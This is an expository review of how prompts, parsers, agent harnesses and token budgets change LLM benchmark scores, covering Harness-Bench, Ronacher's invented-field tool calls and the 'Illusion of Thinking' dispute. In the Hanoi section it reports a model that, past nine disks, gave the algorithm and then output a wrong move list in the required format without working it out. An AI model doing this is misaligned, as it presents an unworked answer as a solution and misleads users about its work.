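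Cho suggests that instructions about process, such as planning and checking, lead the model to describe its work in prose instead of returning only the JSON. If so, the prompt partly causes the failure, because the grader accepts only the JSON object.

A format violation may hide a wrong answer, because the classifier can label an answer as wrong only if it can parse it. Haiku's code blocks hid fields that were too long in the same way. Cho's conclusion that the larger models understood the tasks therefore doesn't follow from the finding that almost all of their failures under the longer prompts were labelled as format violations. Extracting the JSON from the prose in the saved outputs, which Cho mentions as a possible remedy, would have shown how many of Gemini's ten answers were right.

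The two weakest models, Qwen3.5 2B and Llama 3.2, most often failed by changing the wrong file. This accounted for 78 of their 119 failures, and a better parser could not have fixed them. Gemma 4 has about as few parameters but solved 22 of 24 tasks under every prompt, so small size alone doesn't explain the errors.

#### How far to trust the scores

Each score comes from a single run of 24 tasks. The fall from 23 to 14 solved tasks is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.004 by Fisher's exact test, if we treat the tasks as independent), but many smaller differences in the table could be. For example, Qwen3.5-122B solved only one more task with the strict prompt than with the light one.

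Cho sorts the models into four tiers, but three of the tiers contain only one model, so the finding that a "frontier chat model" does best with a light prompt rests on Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The settings also differed. Qwen3.5-122B ran with extended thinking on, while the three small models ran with it off and with a context limit of 4,096 tokens. The limit probably doesn't explain the two low scores, since Gemma had the same limit and didn't score low, but it could have hurt those two models on longer tasks.

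During the strict run of GPT-OSS-120B, the provider Groq's daily token limit ran out, and the last twelve tasks returned empty outputs. Cho noticed this and reran them with a second API key. The model passed nine of the twelve, which raised its score from 50% to 87.5%.

The same thing can happen to a closed model. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) corrects an earlier report that Claude Sonnet 4.6's structured-output mode rejected 62% of the schemas in a test. The test sent 16 requests at a time, but the provider allowed only 20 grammar compilations a minute, and this limit caused 1,459 of the 1,704 supposed rejections.

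### Correct edits with invented fields

In July 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher described a format failure that had appeared only in newer models. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models: Worse Tools*, was investigating a bug report about Pi, a coding harness that anyone can connect to different models. Pi's editing tool takes a file path and a list of edits, each with an old and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field that the schema doesn't have:

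```
{"oldText": "...", "newText": "...", "requireUnique": true}
```

In other calls the extra field was `matchCase`, `in_file` or `oldText2`. In the invalid calls Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the byte, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra fields. Neither older Claude models nor the OpenAI Codex models Ronacher tested made this error.

When Ronacher continued one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the history halved the rate, and Anthropic's strict mode eliminated the failures. Pi returns an error and lets the model try again, but a harness that ended the run at the first invalid call would lose about 89% of tasks with ten edits at a 20% failure rate, and Opus 4.8 would look like a poor programmer.

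The 20% figure may not be typical. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the error, and Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's transcripts.

Ronacher hypothesizes that the errors come from training. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, has a simpler editing tool that takes a path, an old string, a new string and an optional flag. Its client program also silently deletes unknown fields and accepts several alternative names for the known ones. If Anthropic trains its models in this harness or a similar one, a call with a stray field would still complete the task and earn the reward, so training would not discourage the error. The model may also learn that an edit can have one extra option and then make up a name for it in Pi.

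This explanation fits the pattern well, but Ronacher inferred it from Claude Code's published client code and doesn't know how Anthropic trains its models. The position of the error suggests a further cause. The extra field comes right after a long passage of escaped code, where the model must either close the object or add a comma. That may well be difficult for any model, though it doesn't explain why the older ones got it right.

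### Does training on one tool format harm the others?

Model makers train their models on particular tools. OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the documentation for its file-editing tool, says developers need not supply an input schema because the model can already build the call. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.3-Codex describes adopting the company's tools, including this one, as a major way to improve performance. Cursor, which makes a code editor that works with many models, adds familiar tools for each new model, reasoning that models may favour patterns from their training.

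A preference for familiar tools doesn't yet show that training makes a model worse with unfamiliar ones. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in a simulated household. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on 13 tools, then regrouped the same functions into five:

```
trained:    Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
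regrouped:  ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

On the regrouped tools, the trained model completed 2.7% of the tasks, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model. A second training algorithm gave good results on the original tools, but 81.2% of the calls to the regrouped tools were invalid. Some of these calls used names from neither set, such as `GoToLocation`, which resembles the fields Claude invented.

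A more informative training harness prevented most of this. It described each tool in detail and listed the currently usable tools after every step. The model trained with it wrote valid calls 95.7% of the time on the regrouped tools, and its success rate fell only from 86.9% to 69.6%. Kim and colleagues' results support the idea that training can tie a model to one format. They didn't test the other half of Ronacher's hypothesis, that training in a forgiving harness makes a model sloppy, because their environment rejected malformed calls.

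Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) reported a more reassuring result about training in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. They rewrote the tools of a simulated environment in up to 31 ways that allow the same actions. When they trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on the original tools only, its success rate didn't fall on any of the twelve versions they tested. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, did cause damage, with a 26-point drop on one regrouped version. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of versions brought gains of up to 68 points, mainly on versions that were in the mixture or closely related to it. Whether training on one format does harm therefore seems to depend on the method and the setup. Neither study used a model of Claude's size.

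Liu and colleagues also compared eleven models. Nesting a tool's arguments inside another object, as Pi does, barely changed any model's score. This suggests that nesting alone doesn't cause Claude's errors, although the arguments in these tests were probably much simpler than long passages of escaped code. Merging all the functions of a domain into one tool lowered the nine open-weight models' scores by a median of 19 points. The two closed models' scores also each varied by 32 points between equivalent versions. The most robust open-weight models were the newest, from the Qwen3.5 family.

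Willison (2026), commenting on Ronacher's post, asks whether independent harnesses should offer several editing tools and pick the best one for each model. Benchmark designers face the same choice, because giving every model the same tool favours those trained on something similar. Evaluators can find out how much this matters with a small sample of tasks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, about 100 of the benchmark's 2,748 tasks were enough to rank the tool versions for a given model almost as the full set did.

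## Harness-Bench: how the harness changes the gap between models

Harnesses can differ in nearly everything a model reads and can do, not only in the editing tool. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these differences with a crossed design, running each of ten models in all seven harnesses on the same tasks. The gap between one closed and one open-weight model ranged from 2 to 42 points, depending on the harness.

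### Grading the finished work

The main part of Harness-Bench has 274 tasks from office work, software and systems administration, such as reconciling sales records or repairing a failed data pipeline. Ten models attempt every task once in each of seven harnesses, which makes 19,180 runs. The harnesses are OpenCode, OpenClaw, Hermes, Goose, Nanobot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and each keeps its own prompts, tools and error handling. Three of the models are OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. The other seven are open-weight models from the GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma and Qwen families.

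A program grades the files and records that the agent leaves behind. It divides each task into several modules, and the score is

g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where x is 1 if a module passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, and the weights w add up to 1. The factor g is normally 1 but falls to 0 if the agent does something prohibited, such as tampering with a protected file. In one sales-data task, an agent got everything right except the report, which was worth 0.21, and scored 0.79. The grader gives no credit for reasoning, so an agent that works out the right answer but never writes it to a file can score zero.

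### From 2 points to 42

The table shows the mean scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for five of the models and for the two groups:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K3 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B | Mean of the 3 closed models | Mean of the 7 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 69.5 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.9 | 64.2 |
| Codex | 69.8 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 65.4 |
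| OpenCode | 71.0 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 59.3 | 65.1 | 68.3 | 67.0 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 69.6 | 64.6 |
| Hermes | 71.2 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 59.6 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 52.7 | 25.9 | 69.8 | 59.3 |
| Nanobot | 66.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 52.2 | 34.3 | 65.1 | 58.1 |

Qwen trails Luna by 1.8 points in OpenCode and by 42.4 in Goose, almost entirely because Qwen scores much lower in Goose. The two smallest open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, also swap ranks. Qwen leads Gemma by 5.8 points in OpenCode but trails it by 26.8 in Goose, so an evaluator who used only Goose would pick the weaker of the two for OpenCode.

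The average gap between the closed models and the others ranges from just over 1 point in OpenCode to more than 10 in Goose. Qwen accounts for much of that difference, but even without it the gap is about 1 point in OpenCode and 5 in Claude Code, where Kimi K3 does unusually badly. The top of the ranking changes much less, with Sol first in every harness except Nanobot.

The scoring rule also changes the gap. If only fully completed tasks count, Qwen, the open-weight model, leads Luna by 33.2% to 20.4% in OpenCode, while Luna leads by 22.6% to 17.9% in Goose. The 42-point gap in Goose therefore consists mostly of partial credit, which Luna earned on many unfinished tasks and Qwen did not.

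### What Qwen did in Goose

Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of Qwen's runs in each of the two harnesses. In Goose, Qwen made 69 calls to nonexistent tools, 68 of them to a tool called `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode has such a tool, and Qwen made no calls to unavailable tools there. Goose offers a shell, which can display any text file, and a tool for reading images. Other models used the shell to read text files. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also called a text-reading tool that Goose lacks, but it switched to shell commands after receiving the list of available tools.

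The missing tool can explain only part of the collapse, because the 69 calls fell on 33 tasks. Even if Qwen had scored zero on all of them and would have earned full marks with the right tool, they would account for

33 / 274 ≈ 12 points

of the 39-point difference between its scores in OpenCode and Goose.

Qwen also used the image reader on text files 273 times across 153 tasks. These errors were common but rarely made a run fail on their own. Qwen recovered from 40 of the 41 tool errors annotated in a sample of 80 of its Goose runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the wrong type of tool 28 times in its own sample, not far below Qwen's 35, and still scored 66.0 in Goose.

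The larger problem seems to be that Qwen often regained access to the files but then delivered nothing. In a task about recovering calibration certificates, it identified its mistakes, using the wrong tool and an incomplete filename, but repeated both in its next calls. After 17 tool errors it read the program it needed and queried the database, but it never wrote the required plan, and six output files were missing. In OpenCode, Qwen read the same program on its third request, wrote the plan on its eighth and scored 0.92. In two other tasks, Qwen made the main decisions correctly in Goose but kept reconsidering details without writing a plan. In a fourth, it started a call to write a file but didn't finish it.

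Yao and colleagues chose these four cases because Qwen scored zero on them in Goose and at least 0.80 in OpenCode, so they illustrate the failure without showing how common it is. The lack of partial credit and the short runs both suggest that it is common. Half of Qwen's Goose runs ended after five or fewer requests to the model. Its median in OpenCode was 15 requests, and the other nine models had medians of 8 to 15 in Goose.

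It is less clear why the runs ended so early. Qwen may have ended them itself, Goose may have treated a message without a tool call as the final answer, or something may have cut the response short. A parser fault is also possible, because the researchers served Qwen on their own machines. Such a fault is unlikely to have affected every request, since Qwen scored between 58 and 65 in five harnesses, but it could have affected only requests from Goose.

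Qwen did poorly in Goose on some other kinds of work, but on a separate set of 26 tasks with images it scored 50.9 in Goose and 45.9 in OpenCode. That set is too small to show which harness is better.

### Is the model or the harness at fault?

Goose is arguably at fault because it lacks the `read_file` tool that many coding agents have and offers a similar-sounding one for images. Several models confused the two, which suggests that the interface is confusing. It would also be easy for Goose to provide a text reader or translate `read_file` calls into shell commands, much as Claude Code accepts alternative field names.

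Qwen was arguably at fault, because Goose provided everything it needed. The model could read the files through the shell, the error messages showed its mistake, and all nine other models scored at least 52 with the same tools. People want agents that can use unfamiliar interfaces, and a model that identifies an error and then repeats it has a weakness of its own.

Both arguments are sound. The low score is a fair result for Qwen in Goose, and it matters to anyone planning to use that combination. But it is a poor estimate of what Qwen can do, since Qwen scored 65.1 in OpenCode. Adding a text reader to Goose and rerunning Qwen would show how much of the loss comes from the missing tool.

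*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which Kimi K3 repeatedly called the editing tool of OpenHands, another agent harness, without the required content. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures, and it stopped 48 Kimi runs for this reason. In one of them, Kimi had finished designing a repair to a payments program but sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses. Kimi made the error, but the run scored zero because of OpenHands' stopping rule. Kimi did not make this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

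A model can also recover from a mismatch with its harness, so that its score doesn't show the problem. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested a harness that hid its tools behind a search function. After finding a tool, the model had to call it through a general `tool_call` function, but models tended to call the tool by its own name, and the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of 96 runs of the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B on clinical calculations. The model scored the same as when it could see the tools directly, but it used three times as many tokens, so a tighter token limit could have caused failures.

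### The other nine models

Qwen is the extreme case in Harness-Bench. For each of the other nine models, the best and worst harness are between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. Some of that spread is noise, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination once. Their 95% intervals for two comparisons between harnesses extend about 3.5 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.3 points for a single score. The highest and lowest of seven equally good harnesses would then typically differ by

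2.7 × 1.3 ≈ 3.5 points,

where 2.7 is the expected range of seven draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. Luna's spread of 5.0 points is thus not much more than chance would produce, and the 1.8-point gap between Luna and Qwen in OpenCode is effectively a tie. Neither the 42-point gap in Goose nor the 30-point gap in Nanobot could plausibly be noise.

Six of the nine models got their lowest score with Nanobot, so part of the remaining spread reflects a generally weaker harness. Nanobot sometimes removes tool results before the model can use them.

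Stronger models also varied less between harnesses. The rank correlation between a model's mean score and the standard deviation of its seven scores is −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. This overstates the pattern somewhat, because one very low score both lowers a model's mean and raises its standard deviation. Ranking the models by their best score instead gives a correlation of about −0.54, which is weak evidence with only ten models.

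The pattern disappears when only complete solutions count. Sol has the highest mean score and a standard deviation of just 1.9 points, but its rate of fully completed tasks ranges from 23.0% in Claude Code to 32.1% in Hermes. GLM-5.3's rate varies by 13.5 points. Many agent benchmarks give no partial credit, so they may show larger harness effects for strong models than the mean scores here do.

### Strong models in other crossed studies

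Li and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks scored as pass or fail, bear this out. They ran 63 of the tasks once per combination:

| Tasks solved, % | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |

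Claude leads GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30 in Pi, the harness where Ronacher found Claude inventing fields. GLM-5.3 trails Claude by 16 points in OpenHands, ties with it in openJiuwen and leads it in the other two harnesses. Each task counts for 1.6 points, so the smaller differences mean little, but Claude's drop from 36 solved tasks to 19 is too large to dismiss.

One difference is that Pi sets no default time limit on shell commands. A command that hangs can block the run until the task's deadline, and the model gets no error to respond to. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its shell calls in Pi, which protected it from the hangs that hurt other models.

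Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that stronger models benefit more from a fuller harness on some tasks and less on others. They compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a shell, on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On software repair, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. When writing whole programs from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, rose from 42.9 to 51.7.

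### No harness is neutral

The harness can also reverse the ranking of two open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues, who ran every task four times, compared DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M3 on 45 software repairs. DeepSeek led 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex, but MiniMax led 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, MiniMax instead led 87.0% to 50.7% in Codex and trailed 21.0% to 31.0% in OpenCode. An evaluator therefore can't make the comparison fair by choosing the harness in which a model did well on a different benchmark.

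The result for Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode doesn't hold across studies either. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the model on 445 software repairs. It solved 70.1% in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, so OpenCode was its worst harness here, although it had been its best in Harness-Bench. The most likely reason is a limit on response length. In 34 runs, Qwen hit the limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue, and 33 of those runs failed. Yao and colleagues had set the limit to the maximum each model supports, whereas Liu and Han kept the harness's own setting. The tasks and software versions also differed, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

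Liu and Han's main finding is that small differences should be interpreted cautiously. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model changed 26%. With so few tasks, a real difference of 13 points between two harnesses would reach statistical significance only about half the time. But Qwen's 8- to 9-point loss in OpenCode on the larger task set is more than reruns would explain, and in the same study OpenCode helped DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

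Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. As a rough estimate, differences between models accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, differences between harnesses for 12%, particular pairings of model and harness for another 12%, and chance for the remaining 18%. These shares depend on which models and harnesses a study includes. Including one very bad pairing, like Qwen in Goose, would increase the pairings' share.

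On the clinical calculations and the questions about long patient histories, the harnesses differed mainly in how often the model delivered an answer. For the same model, the share of runs with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On the questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points.

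## Reasoning budgets: models cut off before they answer

A model can also fail to deliver an answer because its tokens run out while it is still thinking. A parameter often called `max_tokens` sets the output limit that the reasoning and the answer share. At the limit, generation stops wherever the model happens to be. In simplified form, the log then looks like one of these:

```
while thinking:    "finish_reason": "length", "content": "", "tool_calls": []
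during the call:   "finish_reason": "length", "content": "{\"arguments\": {\"location\": \"Par"
```

The first response has an empty list of tool calls, just as it would if the parser had missed a call, and the second looks like the output of a model that can't write JSON. The finish reason "length" shows that the model hit the token limit, but evaluators can see it only if the harness saves it. Constrained decoding doesn't help, because it can block invalid tokens but can't add a closing brace after the limit is reached.

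A cap that seems generous can still end most long runs. In an invented example, the thinking before each call is equally likely to take any length between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, the call itself needs 500, and the cap is 8,192. The model finishes only if it thinks for at most 7,692 tokens, so the share of calls that the cap cuts off is

(10,000 − 7,692) / (10,000 − 2,000) ≈ 0.29.

In most of these cases (23 of the 29 percentage points), the model is still thinking and the answer is empty. In the rest, the log contains half a call. If the task takes ten calls and one lost call ends the run, the chance of finishing all ten is

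(1 − 0.2885)^10 ≈ 0.03.

The average response would need only 6,500 tokens, so an evaluator who checked only the average would see no problem. An equally able model that thinks half as long would never reach the cap.

### Qwen3 without its thinking

Wang and Sang ran Qwen3 with thinking off because of such a cap, set at 2,048 tokens. That was reasonable for testing whether the Hermes parser could read the models' calls. With thinking on, the server would have reported no calls, and the result would have looked the same as the Qwen2.5-Coder mismatch.

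But the change also took the model out of its default mode. A model that reasons first might call the tool more or less often and might write better programs. The 44 parsed calls per 100 from the 1.7B model are therefore evidence about the parser, but they don't measure how often Qwen3 uses tools in its default mode. Raising the limit would have kept the default mode but given Qwen3 a larger token allowance than the other models. That would probably be the better choice for a leaderboard, since extra tokens don't hurt a model that doesn't need them.

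The recorded limit can also be wrong. Wang and Sang's saved settings listed a limit of 2,048 tokens for seven sets of runs in the plain-text ReAct format, but the real limit was 1,024 because one function in the test program had its own default. The function-calling runs in the same comparison had the full 2,048. When the researchers reran the three main sets at 2,048, the number of solved problems changed by at most one in 100. A model that writes long reasoning could have lost far more from the same mistake.

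### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute over output limits began in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models falls to nearly zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, among others, on four puzzles:

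| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers in a row | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | take n actors and their n agents across a river by boat | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | rearrange n blocks into a given stack | roughly proportional to n |

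The models had no tools and had to write out every move. A simulator checked the list, and a single wrong move made the whole answer wrong. The Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Their thinking also became shorter near that point, although most of the token allowance was unused. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models face a fundamental limit in how their reasoning scales with problem difficulty.

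#### Did the models run out of tokens?

The most widely shared reply, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed constraints on output length. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the lists have these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
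| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

A correct answer for 13 or more disks is therefore impossible within the limit. Lawsen's formula puts the boundary at "12–13" disks, so 12 is the most that fits. But the limit can't explain a failure at eight disks. The prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking, but 25 eight-disk lists would fit within the limit.

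An earlier version of the reply put the boundary at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse. It assumed that the model rewrites the full list of moves after every move, so that the token count grows with the square of the number of moves. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. According to The Decoder, Lawsen has called the reply a joke full of errors. Claude Opus wrote most of it. Some of its points are still correct, and other researchers made them independently.

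Shojaee and colleagues answered the criticism in a later version of their paper and removed the towers with more than 12 disks. Their best argument is that the models made wrong moves early in their solutions. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks at about move 100 of 1,023. If a token limit had cut off a correct solution, every move before the cutoff would have been correct.

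The sudden fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because all-or-nothing scoring makes any small error rate look like a collapse. A model that gets 99% of its moves right, with independent errors, would complete seven disks 28% of the time (0.99^127), eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling was responsible by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It still failed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with sampling. This rules out sampling as the main cause, but a model can also make occasional mistakes without it.

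The paper reports 25 samples per puzzle size, after a filter that kept only responses in the requested format. Accuracy on 25 samples must be a multiple of 4%, but one figure is 18.2%, which would fit 4 correct answers out of 22. The 44.1% for Blocks World is impossible with 25 or fewer samples, so the number of samples evidently varied. This matters because such a filter may drop truncated responses instead of counting them as failures.

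#### Models that declined to write the list

Another explanation for the results on larger towers is that the models did not try to work out the moves. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025) reproduced part of the Hanoi experiment. From nine disks upward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list in the required format without working it out. This would explain why the thinking got shorter even though the model had tokens left.

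The answer is still wrong and would fail a user who needed the list. But a score of zero for nine disks then measures whether the model will write out a tedious list more than whether it can plan. Chan also notes that reading the transcripts would have revealed this, whereas token-count statistics did not.

Lawsen tried to separate the two by asking for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Lawsen describes them as the same models, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both studies. A model can also recall the recursive program without being able to carry it out, so the test measures something different. Shojaee and colleagues had put that algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, which fits Chan's view that the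 models already know the algorithm but have trouble executing it hundreds of times in text.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) avoided long outputs by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials per size, the model still failed from about eight disks. This is good evidence that the length of a single response wasn't the whole problem, although Gemini wasn't in Apple's study and errors could still accumulate, since all 255 moves had to be right. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks, mostly because they moved disks back and forth without making progress.

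#### Puzzles without a solution

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three actor-agent pairs. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, as Lawsen and Chan both pointed out, so the benchmark would have wrongly given a zero to a model that said so. The later version of the paper drops these cases on the grounds that the larger boat they need changes the structure of the puzzle.

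Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases and reported that Gemini easily handled "over 100 agent pairs", although their largest test had exactly 100. That test used a boat that holds four, which makes the puzzle almost trivial. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 99 + 98 = 197 crossings. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where no such routine works. Apple chose an odd way to acknowledge a mistake, but its point about the larger boat is fair.

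Shojaee and colleagues also reply that their models mostly failed from three pairs on, even though three pairs can be solved in 11 moves. Output length can't explain the failures at three pairs. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, a later study from 2026, gives the number of possible positions for n pairs as 2^(2n+1), before removing the unsafe ones. By that count, three pairs have only 128 positions, few enough to list within the allowance. Chan did find that models do much better on three pairs when the prompt uses a traditional name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals", probably because they have memorized the solution.

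The token limit explains why the models of early 2025 failed on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 13 or more disks, and they failed the larger river crossings because those were impossible to solve. Their failures with eight disks and with three pairs were real failures to carry out the task by hand. These failures are weak evidence of how an agent with a shell would perform, since it could write a program to solve the puzzle and run it.

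### Agent scores against token budget

In addition to the cap on each response, an agent harness may limit the total number of tokens across all calls. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how scores depend on this total. It set a separate limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

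For each run, they recorded the token count at which the model first reached its best score. The score at a budget of t tokens is the average over all runs, counting zero for any run that had not reached its best score by then. One long run therefore gives a result for every smaller budget. But a model that knew it had fewer tokens might have worked differently. A run also counted as solved if any of up to 999 submissions was correct, so the score can never fall as the budget grows.

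The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the much larger one in the study. Where the usual budget is a range, it shows the upper end:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
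| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether each submission was right and 8.3 points without it, so part of the improvement comes from information that users rarely have.

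Token budgets still matter on software tasks, despite the small gains there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that gain comes before the usual upper limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had levelled off within its usual 16,000 tokens.

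A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take, using 78 of its own security tasks and 211 software tasks from the research organization METR. Token use rose with human time, with a fitted exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. The exact relationship is uncertain, because AISI's rule of thumb that a minute's work takes thousands of tokens and an hour's work takes millions implies a steeper rise. At the extreme, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch.

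The token budget also affects estimates of the longest task a model can do. AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens, had an 80% chance of completing security tasks that take a human about 40 minutes. Given 50 million tokens, it had the same estimated chance on tasks that take about 4 hours. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

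Evidence on open-weight models is thinner. On 70 security tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. The lag could be larger or smaller at 50 million tokens, but the curves from McFadyen and colleagues cover only Anthropic and OpenAI models, so they don't show which. *IterResearch* (2025) reports that an agent built on a 30-billion-parameter model kept improving on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, as the number of permitted steps rose, which is some evidence that smaller models can also use a larger budget.

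Keeping the lower cap lets AISI compare new results with old ones. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the lower cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate time horizons.

### Equal tokens

Giving every model the same number of tokens sounds fair, but evaluators count tokens in different ways. Much of an agent's input is resent history, and the server can reuse (cache) its earlier work on that text at a much lower price. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that speed up programs, writes the count as a weighted sum:

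C = w_in × T_in + w_cache × T_cache + w_out × T_out,

where T_in is new input, T_cache is input repeated from the previous request and T_out is output, including thinking. Consider an invented run with 100,000 tokens of new input, 2 million of cached input and 50,000 of output:

| Rule | Weights (new, cached, output) | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|
| HPCAgent-Bench, "total" | 1, 1, 1 | 2,150,000 |
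| HPCAgent-Bench, "billed" | 1, 0.1, 1 | 350,000 |
| HPCAgent-Bench, "effective" | 1, 0, 1 | 150,000 |
| Agent in a Bottle | 1, 0.1, 2 | 400,000 |

The last rule comes from *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test in which agents build cheap, reusable tools. With a limit of 500,000 tokens, this run would have ended early under the first rule and finished under the other three. A budget figure therefore means little without its counting rule. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so even a limit on output alone allows some models more text than others.

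Equal turn limits are a poor substitute for equal token budgets. If each turn adds the same amount of text and the harness resends everything, total input over T turns is proportional to T(T + 1)/2. Doubling the limit from 15 to 30 turns then raises total input from 120 to 465 units, almost four times as much. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about research ideas, token use also often rose faster than the message limit.

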